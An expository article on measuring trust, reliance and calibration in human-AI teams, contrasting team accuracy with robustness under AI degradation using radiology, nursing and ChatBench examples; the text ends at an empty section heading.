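# Measuring whether trust in human-AI teams holds under stress, and how that differs from measuring accuracy

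## Trust, reliance and trustworthiness in human-AI teams

A human-AI team is a group of at least one person and at least one AI system working towards a shared goal, in which each member has its own role and depends to some extent on the others. *Multidisciplinary perspectives on human-AI team trust* (Tielman, Bailey and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar definition, which covers arrangements from a doctor with a diagnostic program to a rescue crew with a robot. An evaluator can measure such a team's accuracy by counting how often it reaches the right answer, but must separately assess whether the people in it trust the AI to the right degree. This matters most when the AI begins to fail or the work becomes harder. Some researchers discuss this question as "trust robustness", though the phrase has several incompatible meanings.

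### A radiologist and a diagnostic aid

When a radiologist reads mammograms with the help of software, the software suggests a category for each image on BI-RADS, the scale for grading how suspicious a breast finding looks, and the radiologist gives the final reading. Her trust is an attitude towards the software, namely how far she expects it to help her read the image correctly when she is unsure and a mistake would have consequences. Her reliance is whether she accepts, checks, changes or rejects a particular suggestion. The software's trustworthiness is how well it actually grades images of this kind under the conditions in her clinic. That can change without her knowing, for instance if the hospital buys a new scanner whose images differ from those the software was trained on.

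The usual definition of trust in this field comes from Lee and See's 2004 review, *Trust in automation*. They define it as the attitude that an agent, either a machine or a person, will help someone achieve their goals when the situation is uncertain and that person is vulnerable. The US National Academies' report *Human-AI Teaming* (2022) starts from the same definition. Trust requires both uncertainty and vulnerability. As Tielman and colleagues point out, someone who knows exactly how another party will behave can act on that knowledge and doesn't need trust. The question of trust also doesn't arise if nothing is at stake.

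Lee and See treat trust as an attitude and reliance as a behaviour. They base this distinction on a sequence from the psychologists Ajzen and Fishbein, in which beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions lead to behaviour if circumstances allow. Workload, self-confidence and awareness of the situation also influence reliance. In a test that deliberately raises workload, an evaluator who infers trust directly from behaviour will therefore mistake the effects of workload for a change in trust.

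Mayer, Davis and Schoorman (1995) define trust differently, as a willingness to be vulnerable to another party, which is closer to an intention than an attitude. They also say that people seem trustworthy because of their ability, integrity, and benevolence towards the person who trusts them. Ability applies easily to software, but benevolence is harder to apply because, as Lee and See observe, automation has no intentions of its own and can at most embody those of its designers. The narrower sense of trustworthiness, performance at a task in given conditions, is the most useful for measurement because an evaluator can observe it directly and compare it with what people believe.

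### When trust and reliance come apart

A person can rely on a system they distrust. Our radiologist may have come to doubt the software but still accept its suggestions at the end of a shift, when scans are waiting and there is no time to check each one. In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, a review of how researchers measure reliance on AI advice, Raees and Papangelis (2026) note that people sometimes have to rely on a system they do not trust highly. Doing so may even be sensible. The National Academies committee cites Chiou and Lee's argument that a person can reasonably give a task to an AI that does it worse than they would, if this frees their attention for something more important.

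People can also trust automation without relying on it. Lee and See mention operators who trust the automation and intend to use it but do not have time to engage it, or who find that setting it up takes more effort than it saves. A radiologist who thinks highly of her software might leave it closed for a simple image that she can read faster alone, so her low use of it would be weak evidence of how much she trusts it.

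Some experimental evidence suggests that clinicians' trust in AI can diverge from their reliance on it. *Clinicians’ Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes* reports a pilot study in which clinicians, most of them nurses, judged AI recommendations for short written cases. On average, they reported lower trust in the incorrect recommendations, yet they accepted half of them. The paper suggests that clinicians may accept a recommendation because it looks plausible, saves effort, or is hard to verify independently. The test was small and artificial, and the paper also discusses a study with different results. In that study, Küper and colleagues (2025) found that 223 dermatologists classifying images relied more on correct than on incorrect advice, and relied little on the AI overall. The gap between trust and reliance probably depends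 a good deal on the task and on who is doing it.

Even when someone changes a decision to match the AI's, the change alone does not show why. *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence* reports the reasons radiology residents gave for revising their mammogram readings after seeing AI output. Sometimes the AI had drawn their attention to a finding they had overlooked, and sometimes they trusted it more than their own first judgement. A log of final answers would record both as a switch towards the AI, although it is clear only in the first case that the resident looked at the image again.

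### Calibration, over-trust and automation bias

Trust is calibrated when a person's trust in an AI matches the AI's trustworthiness. Engineers also speak of calibrating a model's stated confidence, so that answers given with 80% confidence are right 80% of the time, but this kind of calibration is a property of the model alone. Over-trust means that a person's trust exceeds what the system can do, and under-trust means that it falls short. The usual concern about over-trust is misuse, where people rely on automation in situations it cannot handle. Under-trust leads to disuse, where people reject help that would have been good.

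Lee and See give examples of both over-trust and under-trust from before the current generation of AI. The crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* failed to intervene when an automated navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before running aground. In paper mills, some operators rejected automated controllers and lost much of their benefit. More recently, *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a scoping review, found studies in which clinicians' trust collapsed after they saw an AI make errors, even though its performance had stayed within the expected range. This is under-trust if their trust fell further than the errors justified.

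Lee and See call the shortfall in trust "distrust", but Tielman and colleagues use that word only for a definite belief that the other party may act against one's interests. They distinguish it from an absence of trust, where a person has not yet made up their mind. The distinction matters in practice because a new user with no opinion and an experienced user with a bad one may both give a low rating.

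To be useful, trust must do more than match a system's capability on average. Lee and See add resolution, which is how finely a person's trust distinguishes levels of capability. If the software's accuracy drops a great deal and the radiologist's trust barely changes, her resolution is poor. They also describe two kinds of specificity. Trust has functional specificity when it differs between parts of a system, so that she might trust the software on calcifications and doubt it on dense tissue. It has temporal specificity when it follows changes in capability from moment to moment. Someone whose trust reflects only the system's long-run record may look well calibrated for months and then trust it far too much when it degrades.

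*Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment* (2026) describes a view common in automation research, that trust is calibrated when the system's trustworthiness causes it. A radiologist who trusts every piece of software with a polished interface will be right about the good ones by luck. Changing the system's trustworthiness and checking whether her trust follows can distinguish her from a discerning colleague. *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI* (2026), a paper on explainable AI, adds that calibration concerns the system's capability under the operating conditions users meet. Knowing that somebody has "high trust in AI" is therefore not enough to judge whether they are calibrated, because it leaves out how trustworthy the system is.

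Researchers usually measure trust with a questionnaire and trustworthiness by performance. Tielman and colleagues list whether the two scores can be meaningfully compared as an open problem.

Automation bias is the tendency to accept automated recommendations while disregarding information that contradicts them. It leads people to act on wrong suggestions and to miss problems that the system did not flag. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, singles out an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues as the clearest estimate of its size. Twenty-seven radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to establish the system's credibility, and 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong. Inexperienced readers rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was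 wrong. Experience reduced the effect, but very experienced readers still dropped from 82.3% to 45.5%. Because the AI was simulated, the experiment measures how people respond to advice they believe comes from an algorithm, and the percentages do not transfer directly to a clinic.

These radiologists may have over-trusted the system, but we cannot tell from their accuracy. Over-trust is an attitude, and the nurses who accepted advice they rated poorly show that people can follow wrong advice without trusting it much.

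This is why researchers have a separate term, appropriate reliance, for following the AI when it is right and not following it when it is wrong. Over-reliance is accepting incorrect advice, and under-reliance is rejecting correct advice. Raees and Papangelis stress that appropriate reliance has to be judged case by case, because a person who always agrees with a highly accurate system will get good results but is merely complying. Some measures therefore score following correct advice and rejecting incorrect advice separately, as RAIR (relative AI reliance) and RSR (relative self-reliance) do. In practice, however, researchers measure trust calibration and appropriate reliance in largely the same way, for example by counting how often users follow the AI's predictions, according to *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment*.

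Well-calibrated trust does not guarantee good results. The National Academies committee cites experiments with conflicting findings. It also cites an explanation for some of them, which is that calibration stops mattering when the person and the automation do well and badly on the same cases. If a radiologist and her software both struggle with the same dense images, knowing when to doubt the software helps her little, because her own reading is likely to be wrong too.

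### What teaming adds to advice-taking

Much of the evidence, like the example so far, concerns one person deciding whether to accept advice from one machine. *What Types of Human-AI Teams Exist?* (Hughes and Habli, 2026) analyses 53 papers that describe experiments on human-AI teams. In 34 of them, the team was one human with one AI, and the person's job was commonly to accept or reject a recommendation and make the final decision. But the term "human-AI team" also covered two people and an AI carrying out aerial reconnaissance. Hughes and Habli doubt that findings transfer freely between such different arrangements, and evaluators should too.

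In the fuller sense of the word, members of a team share tasks, depend on each other's work, and usually deal with each other more than once. Hughes and Habli treat interdependence and the life span of the arrangement as features that distinguish a team from the use of a tool. Repeated interaction gives a person a history to judge from, so an error on Monday can change what they do on Thursday. Interdependence makes trust matter more. *My colleague is an AI! Trust differences between AI and human teammates* cites earlier research in which trust improved team performance especially where members depended heavily on one another. The National Academies committee argues that reliance is too narrow a measure for teams and would also look at cooperation, such as whether a member gives up some benefit of their own when it conflicts with the joint goal.

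Trust in a machine can also pass from one team member to another, with or without direct experience of the machine. Lee and See describe an experiment on warning systems, where false alarms normally make people slower to respond. Gossip that understated the false-alarm rate counteracted this slowing. *You, Me, and the AI* (2025) tested the effect in an online experiment and in an observational study with an embodied AI. In both, a human teammate's trust in the AI strongly predicted the participant's own trust in it. The link disappeared when participants thought the teammate less trustworthy.

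If a respected senior radiologist over-trusts the software, her juniors may well pick up the habit, and her second opinion will then offer less protection against the software's errors than an independent one would. A test that examines people one at a time could miss this.

### AI accuracy and team accuracy

AI accuracy is the share of cases in which the AI's own output is correct. Team accuracy is the share in which the final decision, made by the person and the AI together, is correct. The two can differ widely, and a better AI does not automatically make a better team. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a randomised trial, published in 2024, in which 50 physicians worked through written diagnostic cases. Physicians with access to a large language model had a median score of 76%, compared with 74% for those with conventional resources alone, a difference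 that was not statistically significant. The model alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the physicians without it. These scores graded diagnostic reasoning against a rubric, so they are related to accuracy but do not measure it directly. *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) cites a 2024 analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues for the finding that human-AI teams frequently do worse than one of the parties working alone.

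Team accuracy measured in good conditions can mislead, as a rough calculation from the mammogram experiment shows. The simulated aid was right on 28 of the later 40 images, or 70%. If the readers' success rates with right and wrong suggestions hold across those images, team accuracy is about 62% for the inexperienced readers and 71% for the very experienced ones. With the same success rates and an aid that is right 95% of the time, the inexperienced readers would score about 77% and the very experienced about 80%. A hospital that tested both groups with the better aid would see a gap of less than four points, and would not find out how much more vulnerable its inexperienced readers were until the aid had deteriorated.

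The calculation assumes that people keep their habits when errors become common, but they may not. Some will notice and start checking. Others may abandon the aid and lose its good advice along with the bad, or follow it more closely because they are now short of time. Trust may also shift within a single task. *Active Trust Management for Successful Human-Robot Teaming* (2026), which concerns robots that join human teams in hazardous searches, predicts that each teammate's trust will vary during a mission with their understanding of the situation. An evaluator can't work out any of this from a team's accuracy on an ordinary day, and so needs other measures to learn whether the team will cope when conditions worsen.

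## What accuracy measures and what it misses

Accuracy is still the natural place to start, because it requires only the final decisions and an answer key, and it puts a person alone, an AI alone and the two together on the same scale. *AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust* (Kong, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) compares all three. The online workers in its data answered 61.2% of multiple-choice questions correctly by themselves and 82.4% after seeing an AI's response. Those who had GPT-4o reached 85.1%, while the model alone scored 88.4%. The AI's help therefore made the workers more accurate, but those with GPT-4o would have done slightly better by copying its answers.

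Measuring results also avoids relying on people's impressions of their own performance. AI Frontiers' *How AI Can Degrade Human Performance in High-Stakes Settings* (2025), by three engineers at Ohio State University, cites an experiment by the research nonprofit METR in which software developers took 19% longer with AI tools but believed they had been 20% faster. That experiment measured time, but people could misjudge their accuracy in the same way. Accuracy is also cheap to measure when a computer can test the AI alone. The three engineers argue for testing people and AI together, which they acknowledge is slower and more expensive.

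Accuracy is an imperfect guide to outcomes because it counts every error equally. A missed cancer lowers a radiologist's accuracy by the same amount as an unnecessary recall. Vashistha and Farahi (2024), in *U-Trustworthy Models*, examine this problem for models working without a human partner. They call a model trustworthy if no other model allows better decisions under any of a class of error weightings, only one of which corresponds to accuracy. In their simulations, a well-calibrated model scored well on conventional measures, including accuracy, but led to worse decisions than a miscalibrated model that ranked cases correctly by risk. They recommend scoring models by AUC, the probability that a model ranks a randomly chosen positive case above a randomly chosen negative one. But AUC is also an average over the test cases, so it would not show what happens to a team when its AI gets worse.

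### Two teams with the same score

Team accuracy depends on how good the AI is and on what people do with its advice:

Team accuracy = a·c + (1 − a)·s

Here a is AI accuracy, c is the share of final decisions that are correct when the advice is right, and s is the share that are correct when the advice is wrong.

Imagine two teams that each work through 100 cases with an AI that is right on 90 of them. Team A accepts all of the AI's advice, so it gets 90 cases right. Team B rejects some of the advice. It decides correctly on 85 of the 90 cases where the advice is right and on five of the ten where it is wrong, so it also scores 90%. Now suppose the AI's accuracy falls to 60% and neither team changes its habits.

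| | c | s | c − s | Score when a = 0.90 | Score when a = 0.60 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Team A (follows all advice) | 1.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 90% | 60% |
| Team B (follows selectively) | 0.94 | 0.50 | 0.44 | 90% | 77% |

We can also write the formula as s + a(c − s), so the team's accuracy falls by c − s points for every point of AI accuracy lost. This difference is the team's sensitivity to a decline in the AI. Team A loses all 30 points and Team B loses about 13. In the mammogram experiment described earlier, the difference was about 0.60 for inexperienced readers and 0.37 for very experienced ones.

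The same sensitivity helps Team A when the AI improves. With an AI that is right 95% of the time, Team A would score 95% and Team B about 92%. An organisation that tested both teams with a very good AI and picked the higher scorer would therefore get the team that copes worse when the AI fails.

"Robust" in this example means functionally resilient, in that Team B keeps more of its performance when the AI becomes unreliable. The example does not show whether either team's trust is well calibrated. A small c − s is also not always good. Someone who ignores the AI and is right on 75% of cases, whatever it advises, has a c − s of zero. Her performance won't fall however unreliable the AI becomes, but only because the AI wasn't helping her to begin with.

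Like the earlier mammogram calculation, this one assumes that people's habits stay fixed. It also assumes that the cases the AI newly gets wrong are as hard for people as the ones it already got wrong. If the AI used to fail only on obscure cases and starts failing on obvious ones, people might catch more of the new errors, or fewer if they had stopped looking closely at cases that seem routine.

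It is also hard to estimate s when the AI is good, because the AI makes few errors. Team B's 50% is five out of ten cases, which gives a 95% confidence interval of roughly 19% to 81%. The team's predicted score with the degraded AI could then be anywhere between about 64% and 89%. A trial on an ordinary sample of cases therefore gives a very poor estimate of how the team handles failure, even though it estimates the average precisely.

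### Nurses with good and bad predictions

Ohio State engineers Dane Morey, Mike Rayo and David Woods tested how people respond to good and bad AI predictions in a study published in *npj Digital Medicine* in 2025. In a remote monitoring task, 450 nursing students and 12 licensed nurses each reviewed ten historical intensive-care cases and rated their concern for each patient. *How AI support can go wrong in safety-critical settings* (Ohio State News, 2025) gives the rating scale as 0 to 10. Participants performed well if they rated their concern high for patients who were heading for an emergency and low for the others.

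Participants always saw the patient's demographics, vital signs and laboratory results. They worked under four conditions: without AI, with a predicted percentage chance that the patient would need emergency care, with AI annotations that highlighted relevant data, and with both the prediction and the annotations.

According to AI Frontiers, participants performed 53% to 67% better than they did without AI when the predictions were most correct, and 96% to 120% worse when the predictions were most misleading. These percentages are relative to how well participants separated emergencies from non-emergencies without help. A loss of 100% therefore presumably means that they no longer separated the two at all, and a larger loss that they tended to worry more about the patients who were not emergencies. Annotations alone had a similar but weaker effect, and adding them to the prediction made little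 difference. Ohio State News reports that participants relied on the prediction, shown as a solid red bar, even when the explanatory data did not support it.

An average over these cases could easily look reassuring. The middle of each range, a gain of 60% and a loss of 108%, gives a rough illustration. If an AI gave its best kind of prediction seven times out of ten and its worst kind the other three, performance would still improve by about 10% on average. But in those three cases, the nurses would do worse than if they could not tell the patients apart. Real predictions would mostly fall between these extremes, so the true average depends on how often each kind occurs.

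The study also found that the algorithm struggled with some patients whom participants had assessed easily without it. When a misleading prediction accompanied one of these cases, participants consistently got it wrong. A hospital therefore can't assume that its staff will catch an AI's errors on cases they would have handled well alone.

The size of the effects warrants caution. Most participants were undergraduates, and they rated concern without treating anyone. The percentages are shifts in those ratings, so they can't be used as values of c and s in the formula. Still, the harm from the worst predictions was larger than the gain from the best ones, and only a test that separates good predictions from bad ones could have revealed this.

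### When agreement adds no information

The nurses made mistakes when the AI contradicted what they would have concluded alone. An AI's agreement can also mislead people if they treat it as independent confirmation when they and the AI have drawn on the same information. MIT announced work on this problem on 30 November 2026, and its account, *A new model helps AI and humans team up effectively* (Zewe, 2026), gives the example of a radiologist who assumes her incorrect diagnosis has been verified because the AI agrees with her.

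In the underlying paper, Kong and colleagues model a person choosing between two answers. The person and the AI each have some evidence, summarised by a number that is positive if it favours one answer and negative if it favours the other. The person weights the two numbers, adds them, and chooses according to the sign of the total. Overlap, written λ, is the share of the AI's evidence that the person already has. A fully rational person would allow for the overlap, but someone who treats the two sources as independent counts the shared evidence twice, a mistake known as correlation neglect.

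The model also has a parameter β, which the paper calls trust. It is the weight a person gives the AI's evidence relative to the weight a rational person would give it, so a β of 1 is rational and a lower value means the person underweights the AI. Because β describes what people do with the advice, it is closer to reliance than to trust as an attitude.

For a person who neglects overlap completely, help from a weak enough AI can reduce accuracy when λ is greater than 1 − β/2. With β at 1, this can happen once more than half of the AI's evidence is redundant. The loss in the model is modest. Suppose a person is right 76% of the time alone, an AI is right 65% of the time, and the person already holds nine-tenths of the AI's evidence. Under the model's accuracy formula, they are right about 75% of the time together, and no weaker or stronger AI with the same overlap would do more harm to a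 person with this β. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026), an earlier theoretical paper, describes a similar range in which it is better to withhold a weak AI's advice.

An AI's accuracy does not determine how useful it will be, because an AI whose evidence overlaps more with the person's helps less than an equally accurate one with less overlap. The most accurate team also may not be the one that gives the AI its proper weight. If β falls from 1 to 0.5, overlap can do harm only when it exceeds three-quarters, so underweighting the AI partly compensates for double-counting. A team may therefore score well because two mistakes offset each other, and correcting only one of them could lower its score.

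Kong and colleagues applied the model to ChatBench, an existing dataset of online workers answering questions in mathematics, physics and moral reasoning. Each worker answered first alone and then again after seeing the response of either GPT-4o or the smaller Llama-3.1-8b, both from 2024. The analysis covers 2,199 pairs of answers from 315 workers and gives little support to the idea that double-counting was a serious problem there. The estimated overlap was only about 0.07 for GPT-4o and 0.13 for Llama. The data ruled out the possibility that workers ignored the overlap completely, but could not show how far they allowed for it. Most notably, workers gave the AI little more than a quarter of the rational weight.

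Kong and colleagues estimated the benefit of adjusting trust with a simulation, in which no worker's trust changed. Where worker and AI disagreed, they replaced the worker's final choice with a statistical rule that picked the answer more likely to be right, given the worker's stated confidence and the AI's record on that question over up to 50 attempts. With GPT-4o, this raised accuracy from 85.1% to 87.7%. With Llama, the rule did 1.4 percentage points worse than the real workers. The paper's explanation is that workers could read the AI's answer and judge its reasoning, which the rule could not. The gain over both models together was 0.6 points. Infobae's *El MIT creó un modelo que predice cuándo la IA mejora* (2026) and Sky News Arabia both reported that adjusting trust improved the teams' performance by 2.6 points, but that figure is simulated and applies only to GPT-4o.

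The GPT-4o result also illustrates how a team can gain accuracy but lose resilience. The rule chose the AI's answer in about 92% of disagreements, while the workers chose it in 70%. If people made a habit of following GPT-4o that often, they would become more like Team A and would probably lose more accuracy if the model got worse.

The ChatBench data also allow a rough check of the fixed-habits assumption. Based on the paper's counts, workers with GPT-4o made the right final decision in about 91% of cases when the AI was right and 38% when it was wrong. For workers with Llama, the figures were 92% and 33%. Llama was right 78.7% of the time. With that accuracy and the GPT-4o group's rates, the formula predicts a team accuracy of about 80% for the Llama group, which scored 79.5%. Kong and colleagues' test also found no significant difference in how the two groups responded to right and wrong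 advice.

This makes the assumption more plausible for people who use a weaker AI from the start. It provides much less evidence about people whose AI gets worse, because each worker used only one model. Someone who has used a reliable system for months has had time to form expectations, and possibly to stop checking its output, unlike a worker who starts with Llama.

### Scoring each condition separately

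A defender of accuracy can fairly reply that c and s are themselves accuracies. On this view, the mistake is to average over good and bad conditions, and an evaluator who scores each condition on its own does not need a separate measure of trust. AI Frontiers similarly recommends considering separately the scenarios where the AI excels, struggles and fails.

Separate scores would have distinguished Team A from Team B before the AI declined, and the harm in the nursing study appears only when the results are split by prediction quality. An evaluator can also split results by user. *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise* (Zewe, 2026) reports research on skin-cancer diagnosis in which non-experts deferred to the AI even when it was wrong, while clinicians were more likely to catch its errors. A single average across both groups would hide this difference.

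The approach needs a baseline without AI on the same cases. ChatBench workers scored 38% when GPT-4o was wrong, well below their overall unaided accuracy of around 61%. The questions that GPT-4o got wrong may have been harder for everyone, so this gap does not establish that the AI misled them. The nursing study's results can show harm from the AI because the study included a condition without it.

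Even with a baseline, accuracy by condition does not show why a team failed. A nurse who accepts a wrong prediction may not have looked at the vital signs, or she may have studied them and still missed the error. Her final rating could be the same either way, but reminding her to check would help only if she had not looked. Morey, Rayo and Woods needed further analyses to address this. These suggested that participants did not reliably recognise when the predictions were right or wrong, and that lack of effort was not the explanation.

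Other evidence suggests that trust is related to how people reach an answer as well as to the answer they give. In *Show me the evidence* (2026), an experiment on AI-assisted fact-checking, participants who trusted the AI more were more likely to follow its recommendation (a moderate correlation of 0.43) and used the underlying evidence less (a weak correlation of −0.29). These correlations don't establish that trust caused the difference. When the AI is right, people who follow its advice get the same accuracy score whether or not they read the evidence, but those who don't read it are in a worse position to notice when the AI starts making mistakes. This is one reason to report accuracy together with other measures.

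Accuracy by condition also does not show whether a team will adapt. Suppose two teams each receive 20 pieces of wrong advice and catch ten of them, so s is 0.5 for both. One team misses the first ten errors and catches the last ten because it has worked out what is going wrong. The other catches every second error. If the AI remains unreliable, the first team will probably do much better, but the evaluator can see this difference only by keeping the cases in order.

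## Deciding what should hold under stress

A team that learns to stop following a failing AI has probably lost some trust in it. An evaluator could count this as good or bad, depending on what they wanted the team to preserve. Phrases like "trust robustness" can refer to at least four different things, and a team may do well on one and badly on another.

### Four meanings of trust robustness

Trust persistence is how much of a person's earlier trust remains after a stressor, whether or not the AI still deserves it. Research on trust repair usually aims for persistence or recovery. In *Trust Development in Military and Civilian Human–Agent Teams*, Kox, Siegling and Kerstholt (2022) studied how apologies and communication about uncertainty affected participants' trust in an artificial teammate that gave wrong advice halfway through an online task resembling a house search. An evaluator can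 measure persistence by asking people about their trust before and after the stressor. This doesn't require knowing how accurate the AI is, so the score can't show whether people should have kept their trust.

Calibration robustness is how well trust continues to match the AI's trustworthiness under a stressor. It applies Lee and See's idea of calibrated trust to changing conditions. To test it, an evaluator has to measure both trust and the AI's performance, in normal conditions and under stress. A large fall in trust can be a good result if the AI has become much worse.

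Functional resilience is how much task performance the team preserves or recovers when the AI becomes unreliable. Liu (2026) measures it in *Measuring Human Resilience to Unreliable AI Assistance* by comparing people's performance with a baseline. This comparison doesn't require measuring trust. Liu warns that people who reject all AI advice can look resilient, so an evaluator should also report how much people benefit from the AI when it works.

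Robustness can also be a property of the AI itself. *Trustworthy AI and Robotics and the Implications for the AEC Industry* (2021), a review of research relevant to architecture, engineering and construction, reports that the European Commission's ethics guidelines list robustness among seven requirements for trustworthy AI. The review quotes this requirement as "resilience, accuracy, reliability of AI systems". An evaluator can test these qualities without involving users.

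Campagner, Angius and Cabitza (2023), in *A Question of Trust*, propose a measure of this kind for medical AI, which they call "potential robustness". It is the extent to which a system gives correct advice on cases that are not too similar to its training data. They first run a statistical test of whether data from a new hospital follow the same distribution as the training data. Another test compares the system's performance on the new data with its performance on the original data. They then combine the two p-values:

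k = P(performance) × (1 − P(similarity))

Score = k(1 − ln k)

The score runs from 0 to 1 and is high when the new data clearly differ from the original data but the test shows little evidence that performance differs. The "strong" version tests whether the system does as well on the new data as on the original data, while the "weak" version tests only whether it does better than its worst result across repeated random splits of the original data.

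Campagner and colleagues applied both versions to a model that diagnoses COVID-19 from routine blood tests, which they had trained on 1,736 cases from two hospitals in Milan. On three datasets from Brazil, its strong scores were between 0 and 0.03 and its weak scores were between 0.88 and 0.93. The model failed if it had to match its performance in Milan but was acceptable if it only had to beat its worst result there. The scores are p-values, so a high score may only mean that the new dataset was too small to reveal a difference. Neither score measures whether a doctor in Brazil would notice that the model had become less accurate.

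### How the meanings conflict

Suppose people rate their trust in each of an AI's outputs from 0 to 1, and their average is 0.80 for correct outputs and 0.78 for wrong ones. They keep 97.5% of their trust when the AI is wrong (0.78 ÷ 0.80). This is close to a perfect score if trust should persist, but a failure if trust should track correctness, because people trust the wrong outputs almost as much as the right ones. We can't tell from the ratings whether the team is functionally resilient, since people might have corrected the wrong outputs anyway, or how robust the AI is, since we don't know how often it was wrong.

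Someone who knows that the AI is right about 79% of the time, but can't tell which outputs are wrong, could reasonably give every output a similar trust rating. Their trust would match the AI's average accuracy but have poor resolution. Before interpreting the result as a measure of calibration, an evaluator should therefore check whether participants had any information that could have exposed the errors.

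Researchers have drawn opposite lessons from trust that survives errors. *Almost Human* (de Visser, Monfort and colleagues, 2016) reports three experiments in which participants received advice from a computer, an avatar or a human agent, and the advice gradually became less reliable. Trust in the more human-like agents was more resistant to breaking down, which the paper calls "trust resilience". The effect was larger under greater uncertainty, but it largely disappeared when the agents used human-like behaviour to repair trust. People may forgive human-like agents more easily because they expect humans to make mistakes.

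The word "resilience" makes this sound like an advantage, although the advice was getting worse. Security researchers take the opposite view. *When AI Persuades* (Fan, Zhang and Yuan, 2026) studies attackers who attach persuasive explanations to wrong answers, and counts the trust people keep in those answers as a measure of the attack's success.

Which view is right depends on how far trust should have fallen. Suppose trust and reliability could be measured on the same scale, and an adviser's reliability fell from 100% to 70%. If trust fell to 50% for a computer and 65% for a human-like agent, both scores would be too low, but trust in the human-like agent would be better calibrated. If reliability had fallen to 40% instead, both scores would be too high, and trust in the human-like agent would be further from its actual reliability. An evaluator therefore has to compare trust in each agent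 with that agent's reliability, because comparing the two agents shows only which one people continued to trust more.

The effect is also uncertain. Hapsari, Stemler and Pieschl (2024), in *Trust Resilience in Pedagogical Agents*, replicated the experiment with 60 people who guessed the meanings of 96 foreign words. A human, a robot, a smart speaker and a computer gave recommendations whose reliability declined from 100% to 67.5%, 50% and finally zero. Trust declined differently for different agents, but there was little evidence that it was resilient for any of them. The study was small and used a different task, so it doesn't refute the earlier finding. A lack of resilience may be reassuring here, because nobody should keep trusting an adviser that is always wrong.

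Some researchers on teamwork also doubt that restoring trust is the right general aim. *Active Trust Management for Successful Human-Robot Teaming* proposes "trust satisficing" instead of trust repair. It argues that both trust and the need for it fluctuate even in normal operation, so the goal should be to keep trust adequate for the situation, for example by adapting the robot's behaviour or by giving people more responsibility when a decision involves a value judgement. If trust normally fluctuates, researchers who measure it only once before and once after a stressor could mistake an ordinary dip for damage. A comparison group that does the same task without the stressor would help distinguish the two.

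### Trust caused by trustworthiness

Jacovi, Marasović and colleagues (2021), in *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence*, give a more precise account of when trust is deserved. They argue that people always trust an AI to do something in particular, such as give correct answers or protect private data. They call this a contract, and it applies in a particular context. An AI is trustworthy with respect to a contract if it can keep that contract. A person's trust is warranted if the AI's trustworthiness causes that trust, so changing the AI's capability could, at least in theory, change the person's trust.

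Trust can be unwarranted even when the AI is good, as when a radiologist trusts any software with a polished interface. In normal conditions, she may be hard to distinguish from a more discerning colleague, which is a strong reason to test trust under stress.

Jacovi and colleagues suggest a test with three steps:

1. Measure how much the person trusts the AI.
2. Change the AI's real trustworthiness, for example by handicapping it, improving its predictions, or replacing it with an oracle.
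3. Measure trust again.

They use the amount of change to judge how far the trust is warranted. In the radiology example, an evaluator could switch to a version of the software that is right 70% of the time instead of 90%, and let the radiologist read enough images to encounter the additional errors. It would be better not to announce the switch, because the announcement itself might lower her trust.

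However, the evaluator has to consider whether the change in trust was in the right direction and of a reasonable size, as well as how much trust changed. If the software became slightly worse and the radiologist stopped using it, her trust would have changed a great deal, but she would have overreacted.

Trust may also fail to change because the person could not have detected the problem. Jacovi and colleagues argue that trust in a model's correctness depends on whether people can see the patterns that separate its correct answers from its incorrect ones. They discuss a model that is right only half the time on a task with two possible answers, which is no better than chance overall. If an explanation reveals that the model is more reliable for some kinds of cases than others, people can still learn when to believe it. A radiologist who never finds out which readings were wrong cannot learn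 these patterns, so the test would partly measure the quality of her feedback.

Because trust requires something to be at stake, they also argue that asking people whether they trust a model on a trivial task measures neither trust nor trustworthiness. A stress test should therefore use a task that takes effort and in which mistakes have consequences. It also needs a way to establish how trustworthy the AI is. *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment* argues that this is impossible for many decisions that have no known correct answer.

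### A two-part requirement

The test that Jacovi and colleagues propose shows whether trust changes when it should, but not whether it also changes when it shouldn't. A fuller requirement for calibration robustness has two parts:

1. Trust should change when the AI's trustworthiness changes, in the same direction and by a reasonable amount.
2. Trust should not change because of disturbances that are irrelevant to the AI's trustworthiness, such as its tone of voice or the user's fatigue.

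This combines work on warranted trust with research on how appearance and voice affect trust, and it is not an established standard. Each part is easy to satisfy alone. Someone who never changes their mind meets the second part, and someone whose trust falls at the slightest disturbance may appear to meet the first.

An evaluator should also test the two kinds of change together. For example, a radiologist's trust in good software might be 80 out of 100 whether the software speaks in a flat or confident voice. When the software deteriorates, her trust might fall to 50 with the flat voice but only to 75 with the confident one. An evaluator who varied the voice only with good software would see no effect, and would miss that the confident voice weakens her reaction to the decline.

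*Meaningful Communication but not Superficial Anthropomorphism Facilitates Human-Automation Trust Calibration* (Carter, Loft and Visser, 2023) shows that tone of voice can matter. In the experiment, 98 undergraduates identified ships through a simulated submarine periscope, with advice from an automated system. The advice was right half the time; it was always right in clear conditions and always wrong in fog. Some participants saw a humanoid avatar and others saw a camera lens. The system spoke in a monotone, with random inflections, or with inflections that fell when the advice was right and rose on whichever part was wrong.

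The meaningful inflections improved both trust and its calibration compared with the other two voices. The avatar had no detectable effect. A rising tone was relevant when it marked an error but not when it occurred at random. By the same rule, an evaluator can call another disturbance irrelevant if knowing about it would not help predict whether the AI is right. The result doesn't show that an expressive voice would work as well in practice, because the simulated system signalled all its errors and a real one would miss some.

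The avatar result seems to conflict with the greater trust resilience that de Visser and colleagues found. But the experiments differed in several ways, and the system in the periscope task was not designed to become less reliable as the task went on. Carter and colleagues' theory also predicts that any extra trust from a human-like appearance will fade as people see how the system performs. To learn whether appearance distorts trust, evaluators should therefore measure trust both early and late in a session.

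### A rare error by a good system

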